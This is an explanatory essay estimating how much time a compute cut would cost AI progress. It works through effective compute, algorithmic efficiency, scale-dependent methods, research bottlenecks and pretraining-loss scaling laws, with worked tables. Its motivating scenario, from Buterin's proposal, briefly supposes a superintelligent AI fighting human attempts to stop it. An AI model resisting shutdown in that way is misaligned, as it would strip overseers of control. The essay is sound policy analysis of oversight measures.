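# How smoothly AI capabilities follow effective compute, and whether compute can be converted into time

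## What does it mean to convert a compute cut into lost time?

Compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run AI models, has grown very quickly since 2020, and the models have improved along with it. People who want to slow AI down often propose restricting compute because a government can count, locate and switch off chips, which it cannot do with ideas. Anyone weighing such a proposal needs to know how much time a given cut would gain. One way to estimate this is from the past growth of compute: if the leading models used a tenth as much compute a year and a half ago, a tenfold cut should gain a year and a half. Whether this estimate is sound depends on how AI progresses, and partly on what "lost time" means.

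Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, writes in *d/acc: one year later* that he would rather rely on legal liability for the harm that AI causes. But if he became convinced that something more "muscular" was necessary, he would want the world to be able to reduce available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical period, to give humanity more time to prepare. In one version, industrial AI chips would contain a trusted component and would keep running only if three major international bodies signed off every week. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Buterin's technical premise is that the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations, so having 10 to 100 times less of it could decide whether humans win a fast-moving struggle against a runaway superintelligent AI. He calls the pause a temporary stopgap because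 a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

Buterin specified the size and duration of the compute cut, but not how far behind its normal course the cut would leave AI. We can't read that directly from either number.

### What developers use compute for

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), regards most other techniques in the field as ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer sets the model tasks and rewards successful answers or actions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains that RL teaches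 models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants, among other things.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One Nvidia H800 chip, running at 30 percent of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would take more than 50,000 years to do that many operations. A hundred thousand of them would take about half a year.

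The final training run uses a small part of a developer's chips. Much of the rest is experiment compute, used for research runs that test ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably have a somewhat larger share of the FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often. Inference compute is used to run finished models, including the long reasoning that many models now do before they answer. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

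A cut in the world's chips may therefore not cut the training compute of the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) by the same proportion, because companies would choose what to give up. Epoch AI also points out that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. The simplest calculation leaves out both factors and treats a tenth of the chips as a tenth of the training compute.

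Better methods complicate the count further, because they do the same work with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency is the compute that a reference year's methods need to reach a given performance, divided by the compute that today's methods need. Despite the name, it also includes gains from better training data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI describes it as the larger budget that a developer has in effect thanks to better software. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in last year's terms, which is how much a developer using last year's methods would have needed to match it.

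### The formula and a worked example

A quantity that grows by the same factor *g* every year grows by *g* to the power *t* in *t* years. To find how long it took to grow by a given amount, set that power equal to the size of the cut and solve for *t*:

years = log(size of cut) / log(yearly growth factor)

Any base of logarithm gives the same answer. The time lost is proportional to the logarithm of the cut, so a hundredfold cut (Buterin's 99 percent) means losing twice as many years as a tenfold cut (his 90 percent).

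Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The threefold figure is an older Epoch AI estimate, which Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) repeats. With 4.5 in the formula, a tenfold cut comes to 1.5 years, which is how long ago frontier training runs used a tenth as much physical compute. But the cut sets developers back less than that, because they keep the algorithmic improvements made since then. The setback is how long ago the frontier was at the level the cut reduces it to. Effective compute grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year, so it was ten times smaller only 0.9 years ago.

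The recovery time is how long the frontier takes to reach its old level again while a cut lasts. For a cut that holds compute at a tenth, it is 2.1 years, although the setback is only 0.9 years. Recovery takes longer because effective compute grew through both more compute and better algorithms before the cut, and only the algorithms keep improving after it. At threefold a year, they take 2.1 years to make up a factor of ten.

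After two years with compute cut to a tenth, effective compute stands at 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9 of its starting level. Without the cut, it would have grown 13.5-fold each year, to about 182 times the starting level. The gap is therefore a factor of about 200, which takes about two years to close at 13.5-fold growth a year. The cut leaves the world about two years behind because effective compute ends the two years almost where it began. A hundredfold cut over the same period would leave it 2.9 years behind.

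Policymakers usually care most about the delay, or how much later a milestone arrives because of the cut. The delay depends on what happens when the cut ends, which differs between switching chips off and preventing their manufacture. Suppose the rates are the same as before and a tenfold cut is lifted after two years. If factories had kept making chips and builders had kept housing them, all of that hardware would start up at once, and the frontier could return to the uncut path as soon as developers had trained new models. Only milestones due during the cut or shortly after it would have come late. If the old chips came back but nobody had built new ones, the frontier would be about 1.2 years behind. If the chips were gone for good and growth resumed from a tenth, the full two years would remain. Construction during the cut therefore matters, since a one-gigawatt data center takes about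 two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

All of these figures assume that algorithms improve as fast during the cut as before it.

### How fast training compute is growing

The newest estimates hardly change the compute side of the example. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000-fold. At fivefold growth, physical compute was a tenth of today's level 1.4 years ago, and the interval gives a range of 1.3 to 1.7 years.

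Gains in algorithmic efficiency are much less certain and affect the results more. One Epoch AI researcher's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) also mentions rumors of tenfold gains. For a tenfold cut in training compute, the formula gives the following results.

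| Yearly growth of training compute | Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Setback (years) | Recovery time (years) | Effective compute after two years of the cut (start = 1) | Distance behind the uncut path by then (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× (illustrative) | 3× (illustrative) | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 5× | 2× | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 5× | 3× | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 5× | 10× | 0.6 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.4 |
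| 5× | 50× | 0.4 | 0.6 | 250 | 1.0 |

With efficiency growing tenfold a year, a two-year compute cut of 90 percent would slow progress rather than pause it. The frontier would regain its old level after one year and end the second year ten times above it. To keep the frontier at or below its starting level for the full two years, Buterin would need a 99 percent cut, the upper end of his range.

Another difficulty is that the fivefold trend describes the models with the most training compute, which have not always been the best models. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but still outperformed it on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI had put its effort into RL on a smaller model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's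 training compute, which is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, counting physical compute alone, a tenfold cut would take the best models back more than five years, to well before GPT-4. Developers who kept today's methods should not fall back that far. This is a good reason to do the conversion in effective compute, but most of the growth in effective compute in those years then comes from the efficiency term, which researchers know least about.

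Epoch AI expected the trend to return to faster growth, and the developers' purchases make that plausible. It estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

There are several reasons to expect training compute to grow more slowly over a longer period. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than chip production only while developers lengthen their runs or use a larger share of the world's chips. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch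 AI expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months and extending them further makes little economic sense. Larger projects also take longer to prepare, and Epoch AI has estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. In 2025, it judged that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years.

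With slower growth in training compute, the same cut would mean a longer setback. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, a tenfold cut would mean a setback of 1.1 years instead of 0.9. The recovery time would stay at 2.1 years because it depends only on algorithmic efficiency.

### When the conversion holds

Converting a compute cut into lost time takes simple arithmetic, but the result describes AI capabilities only if capability follows effective compute without jumps, the yearly rate of progress is stable, and the abilities people fear follow the same curve as average capability.

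Sudden jumps in ability matter because effective compute affects the public only through the abilities it produces. If an ability improves gradually as effective compute grows, a tenfold cut reduces it by a moderate, predictable amount. If it appears all at once at some level of compute, a tenfold cut removes it completely when the frontier is past that level by less than a factor of ten, and otherwise has no effect on it. Because such an ability is either present or absent, it makes no sense to speak of losing "nine months' worth" of it. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an older defense of the view that compute is the main driver of progress, relies on the finding that average scores over broad collections of tasks rise smoothly with scale. It treats abilities that emerge suddenly as perhaps the most significant barrier to prediction, but argues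 that they occur mainly in narrow tasks.

Recent evidence suggests that AI progress has not kept a stable rate. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly two to three times faster than other models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a sharper change at OpenAI, whose models' average error in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. When the rate changes like this, a year no longer corresponds to a fixed amount of progress. The setback is calculated from past rates, while recovery time and delay depend on future rates. The cut itself may change those future rates, because researchers find better algorithms partly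 by running experiments, which need chips. If the illustrative threefold yearly gain in efficiency fell to 1.5-fold under a cut, recovery would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1.

The remaining condition concerns which abilities are at stake. Buterin worries about a superintelligent AI that fights human attempts to stop it, and a model's average score over many tests may be a poor guide to that. The same change in training helps some skills more than others. From about September 2024, new RL techniques let developers reach a given performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, but Epoch AI notes that the saving varied from benchmark to benchmark. A company under a compute cut would also decide where to spend its remaining compute. It might well maintain its models' programming skill, which customers pay for and which is also useful for breaking into computer systems, and let the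 average fall.

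## Does a tenfold cut in chips divide effective compute by ten?

Some algorithmic methods save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a run with a tenth of the FLOP can have less than a tenth of the effective compute. The arithmetic so far has ignored this by treating algorithmic efficiency as a single multiplier for runs of every size. Developers also use chips for experiments and inference, so a developer that lost nine tenths of its chips would have to cut back on one or both of these as well as on training.

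### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can measure how fast algorithmic efficiency grows across the whole field by picking a level of capability and plotting how the least compute any model has used to reach it falls over time. They can also fit a statistical model to the compute, performance and release dates of many AI models.

Both approaches have little data to work with because developers rarely publish their training compute. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240-million-fold a year, which is implausible.

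The threefold yearly gain in the earlier examples comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Dozens of alternative statistical models gave a wide range of results, and a recalculation with newer data has a 95 percent interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates of about the same size: a guess of fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a calculation of threefold from the falling prices of open models. The best guess of tenfold in the table above is higher partly because it also includes RL and other post-training.

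The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster rates. It finds that the least compute any model needed to reach a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. This catch-up rate is relevant because developers recovering from a cut would have to regain, with a tenth of the compute, a level they had already reached. At these rates they would need seven to ten months, instead of the 2.1 years that a threefold rate gives. That is probably too optimistic, since the trend comes from years in which developers had more and more chips for experiments.

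Rates this fast are hard to reconcile with how little model designs seem to have changed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet Epoch AI points out that the two designs don't look very different. Better training data probably explains part of the gap. The other likely reason is that a few old innovations have become more valuable as training runs have grown.

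### Methods that save more compute at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023 to individual innovations. They trained small Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to Transformers from the earlier LSTM design, predicted a total gain of 21.7-fold, but the combined improvements delivered only 7.9-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold estimate.

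They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes to see how the loss fell as compute grew. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, they fitted this formula:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × (training compute)^(−*α*)

The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one at a lower loss. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. A Transformer without four later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so those improvements help about equally at every scale.

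At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the extrapolated gains total 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 352-fold, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text accounts for another 3.7-fold. Both changes matter more in larger runs, and together they make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware.

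The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude on the LSTM side, so small errors in the exponents have large effects. Narrowing or widening the gap between the exponents by 25 percent would change the total to 485-fold or about 36,000-fold, respectively. Progress at a modest scale also seems to have been faster than these experiments imply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of this came from abandoning LSTMs. Better data might explain some of the difference, since Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

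Other studies also find scale dependence, though their evidence is uneven. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separated innovations that help at any scale from those that mainly help large models. Co-author Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that three innovations that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold on a model with 165 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Josephson puts the gains from scale-dependent innovations at 10-fold to 50-fold or more. Multi-query attention, for example, saves memory. It made little difference to the small models researchers first tried it on in 2019, but became important once memory limited large models.

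In a discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that researchers had first developed the three largest advances at tiny scale, and that the experiments showed nothing about scale dependence. Both objections are reasonable, but even when researchers discover a method at tiny scale, the size of its benefit can still depend on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the effect. They credited mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text, with a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The estimates differ, but within each study the gain grows with compute. A few methods help less as compute grows. Filtering out poor training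 data, for example, helps small runs, but according to one study that Forethought cites, it stops helping when compute is plentiful.

### What scale dependence does to the conversion

Davidson illustrates the effect with made-up numbers for mixture of experts: a gain of 1.1-fold in runs of 10²⁰ FLOP and of fourfold in runs of 10²⁵. If the gain grows as a power of compute, each tenfold increase multiplies it by the same amount. There are five such increases between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵, so the amount is

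(4 / 1.1)^(1/5) ≈ 1.3

If a developer's run shrinks from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, its compute falls by a factor of 10 and its method's advantage over the older design falls by a factor of 1.3. Its effective compute, measured in terms of the older design, therefore falls about 13-fold. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published the exponent for the full set of methods that a leading developer uses. The same calculation with the fitted exponents for Transformers and LSTMs gives a drop of about 24-fold (10 to the power 0.093/0.067).

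Both results depend on using an older method as the unit. Measured in terms of the developer's current methods, a tenfold cut in training compute divides effective compute by exactly ten, because only the FLOP change. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of unit matters. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same methods, algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all relative to ordinary Transformers if the gain over them is assumed to be a constant twofold.

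The choice of unit doesn't change the number of years, as long as the cut and the growth rate are both expressed in the same one. It is a mistake to combine a plain tenfold cut with a growth rate that already includes gains from scaling. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and measured efficiency threefold. On the mixture-of-experts figures, growth in compute accounts for a factor of about 1.2 in that threefold gain, and new methods for the remaining factor of 2.5. Correcting for this raises the setback from a tenfold cut only from 0.85 to 0.95 years. But the recovery time rises from 2.1 to 2.8 years, because the gains from scaling stop when compute stops growing. With the exponents for Transformers and LSTMs, new methods account for a factor of only 1.6, and recovery takes 6.7 years. That is an extreme case, because the switch from LSTMs was by far the largest gain that Gundlach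 and colleagues found.

The way AI companies calculate the rates they quote affects how much scaling is hidden in them. Davidson describes two methods, again with made-up numbers. Suppose a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. It can estimate how much compute its 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is about 3.3-fold. Or it can test how well the 2026 methods perform with the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that performance, the gain is 2.5-fold.

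The second calculation is the right one if compute stays fixed. Davidson guesses that the rumored tenfold gains come from the first calculation, but expects the difference to be small because a company's training compute grows only a few-fold between one measurement and the next. By contrast, estimates that compare today's methods with those of a decade ago include the effect of many years of scaling. This is a good reason to trust recent year-to-year figures more than long historical averages. Even so, algorithmic progress of 3.3-fold a year makes up a factor of ten in 1.9 years, and progress of 2.5-fold a year does so in 2.5 years.

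### Losing the compute for experiments

A cut would also slow the search for new methods, because experiments use most of a developer's research compute. How much it would slow depends on whether researchers can make up for missing chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) simply assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. Most economic models of AI research combine compute *K* and labor *L* into one measure of research effort:

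effort = [*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *a* is the weight of compute, and *ρ* determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*). If the elasticity is well above one, extra researchers can largely replace missing compute. If it is zero, research requires the two in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding chips achieves nothing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an intermediate case with *ρ* = −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83. In that case, with compute held fixed, an unlimited supply of researchers could raise research output at most 32-fold.

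In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from labor to compute. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labor good substitutes. They then assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models, which means each experiment has become more expensive as the models have grown. With compute measured in these near-frontier experiments, the elasticity was about zero.

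The table shows how a tenfold cut in experiment compute would play out at different elasticities. It assumes that compute and labor have equal weight, that the number of researchers stays the same, and that efficiency was tripling every year before the cut. It also assumes that the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency is proportional to research effort, and it leaves out scale dependence.

| How well labor replaces compute | Research effort after the cut | Yearly efficiency gain | Recovery time (years) |
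|---|---|---|---|
| Cut has no effect on research | 100% | 3× | 2.1 |
| Elasticity 2.58 | 46% | 1.7× | 4.5 |
| Elasticity 0.83 | 28% | 1.4× | 7.6 |
| Elasticity 0 | 10% | 1.1× | 21 |

Even with good substitution, recovery takes more than twice as long as it would if the cut didn't slow research. In the model behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, the number of near-frontier experiments is proportional to research compute divided by the compute of a final training run, so a cut that shrinks both tenfold leaves the number unchanged. Developers could run as many experiments as before, each a tenth of the size, to find methods for models a tenth of the size. The last row therefore doesn't follow from that estimate. Research would slow that sharply only if developers needed experiments at the old scale.

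The estimates are weak. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that the ratio of research compute to training compute was the same in every company and year, and they warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if it wasn't. Neither version of the model is clearly right. The version based on raw compute has better data, but if it were complete, adding the size of the largest models should not have changed the result.

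AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named compute for large experiments as a likely bottleneck, and were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones. Some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale, so a developer limited to small runs might discard them. But better judgment about which experiments to run lets a developer learn more from the same compute. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this skill in AI systems by giving them 40 hours on one chip and scoring the best result they achieve.

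### Reinforcement learning and inference

Training FLOP indicated a model's capabilities fairly well when almost all of it went into pretraining and the model answered immediately. Now that developers also rely on RL and long reasoning, the same amount of FLOP gives different results depending on how they use it. For example, Gundlach and colleagues note that reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold saving in pretraining compute but also substantially higher inference costs.

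Researchers can plot how pretraining loss changes with compute, but Forethought knows of no comparable curve for the gains from new RL methods. It says one is hard to obtain because RL follows many other training steps that also affect the result, and because its main benefit may be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which is difficult to measure. Some evidence suggests that RL works better on larger models. A developer can only reward a model for succeeding at a task if it sometimes succeeds, and several studies found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. If this holds at the frontier, a cut in pretraining compute would also reduce what each unit of RL compute achieves. Forethought considers this likely but says the evidence isn't conclusive.

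A cut in inference compute can reduce the number of copies of a model at work without making each copy less capable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) observes that a given model solves harder problems with more inference compute. A developer left with a tenth of its inference compute could still let the model reason as long as before if it served a tenth as many requests. A developer could also recover part of the lost performance by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer.

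The FLOP count also leaves out the compute used to train other models that a model learned from. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the usual count covers only the small model's training. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but doesn't by itself take developers beyond what the larger model can do.

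### How developers could respond

After a cut in chips, developers would still have the models they had already trained. They could distill those models or continue RL on them, and so benefit from compute spent before the cut. They could also give their largest training runs priority for the remaining chips. Research takes half of OpenAI's compute, and final runs have taken only about a tenth of that, or 5 percent of the total. If the company lost 90 percent of its chips, it could in principle still do a final run of the old size with about half of what remained, and the effective compute of its next model would hardly fall.

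To do this, OpenAI would have to give up most of its experiments and customers. Fewer experiments would slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and fewer customers would leave less money for new chips. A tenfold cut could therefore reduce effective compute by much less than tenfold in the first year, then put developers further and further behind where they would have been. The less well researchers can substitute for compute, the faster that gap would grow.

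A legal limit on the size of training runs would stop developers from protecting their largest runs in this way. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters also wanted to ban some research on algorithms, partly because they expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold every year. If much of that decline came from scaling, a fixed limit would hold back capabilities for longer than they assumed, and the ban would be less necessary.

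## Does pretraining loss fall steadily enough to serve as a clock?

The conversions so far only go as far as effective compute. To say how much worse a model gets when effective compute falls, we need a measure of performance that closely follows effective compute. Pretraining loss has the best-established link. In experiments that vary only the size of the training run, loss falls along a smooth curve, but over time it has fallen much less evenly. OpenAI's models had about the same loss in late 2025 as in early 2023, and then their loss dropped quickly in 2026.

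### What loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.2 after "I really like", its loss on that token is 1.61. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 would give zero. The model's overall loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test text. Developers use a text that the model didn't see in training, because otherwise it could do well from memory.

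Reversing the logarithm converts a loss of 0.91 to a typical probability of about 40 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47 percent.

Pachocki treats predicting text and compressing it as the same task, since a better predictor needs fewer bits to store a text. According to Kaplan, loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It works well for this because every token counts toward it, so even a small improvement in the model shows up. But loss describes only the base model. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that reasoning at length before answering doesn't lower it. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have about the same loss, although o3 is far more capable.

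### The formula for loss

The best-known scaling law for loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 Transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is that from its limited training. *A* and *B* scale these two terms, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

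Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget *C* has to trade a larger model against more data. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*αA*/*N*^*α* = *βB*/*D*^*β*

The two terms therefore keep the same ratio at every budget and shrink at the same rate. For that to happen, *N* must grow as *C*^(*β*/(*α*+*β*)) and *D* as *C*^(*α*/(*α*+*β*)). Substituting these into the formula gives

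*L* − *E* ∝ *C*^(−*αβ*/(*α*+*β*)) ≈ *C*^(−0.154)

The left side is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. Cutting compute tenfold multiplies it by 10^0.154, or about 1.4.

In percentage terms, the total loss changes much less than the reducible part. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. With a tenth of the compute, the reducible part would be about 0.35 and the total would be 5 percent higher, at 2.04.

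Later fits give different exponents. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the original data from a published chart and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With these, a tenfold cut in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 1.5. The exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted directly to compute gives a factor of only 1.24. The fits may differ partly because the full formula is hard to fit. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), which still uses the formula, explains that fitting it requires near-best results for many combinations of model size and data, whereas fitting a curve of loss against compute requires only the best result at each budget.

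These disagreements over the exponent don't change the estimate of lost time if the exponent is constant over the whole range and effective compute grows at a steady rate. The exponent then affects the cut and the yearly growth equally, so it cancels out. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, from fivefold growth in training compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. With an exponent of 0.154, reducible loss shrinks by a factor of 1.52 every year, so a compute cut that raises it by a factor of 1.42 undoes 0.85 years of progress. With an exponent of 0.093, the yearly factor is 1.29 and the same cut raises reducible loss by a factor of 1.24, which also undoes 0.85 years.

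### How scaling laws bend and change

Researchers have already had to make one important revision to their scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, described loss as the sum of two falling terms, one for model size and one for the number of training steps, with no constant floor like *E*. It led developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. For ten times the compute, it recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended about 3.2 times as many of each.

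"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced part of its disagreement with the 2020 experiments to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model and which developers lower as training goes on. The 2020 experiments lowered it on the same schedule in every run. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, and contributed to the view that model size should grow faster than data. Most of the earlier models were also much smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

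Chinchilla, the model trained to test the new rule, used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The formula suggests that a model with Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues count the new rule as one of the main algorithmic gains of the decade. A scaling law describes what developers get from compute with the methods they use at the time, and correcting the law can improve a model as much as several times more chips would.

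The formula may also bend. When Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each compute budget on logarithmic axes, the points followed a slight curve, and straight lines through the first, middle and last thirds had different slopes. They left this curvature out of their formula. Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible form for such cases, the smoothly broken power law. With a single break it is

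*L* − *E* = *b* · *C*^(−*c*₀) · [1 + (*C*/*d*)^(1/*f*)]^(−*c*₁*f*)

Here *b* sets the overall size, *d* is the amount of compute at which the curve bends, and *f* sets how gradual the bend is. Loss falls with exponent *c*₀ well below *d* and *c*₀ + *c*₁ well above it, so the exponent is smaller above the bend if *c*₁ is negative. If the exponent were 0.154 below the bend and 0.10 above it, a tenfold cut in compute would multiply reducible loss by 1.42 if the cut were entirely below the bend, by 1.26 if entirely above it, and by something in between if it crossed the bend.

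A bend like this makes it harder to forecast larger models than to estimate the setback from a compute cut. Developers have already done training runs of the size they would return to after a cut, so they know that part of the curve, but they can't know about a break beyond their largest run.

### OpenAI's record since 2022

Until recently, outsiders could study loss only in experiments far smaller than a frontier training run. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same test set of code from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

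Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses against release date, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by about 0.156 a year after that.

Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Under these laws, if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same fraction every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller in absolute terms. For the fall to speed up, effective compute must grow faster or the curve must change.

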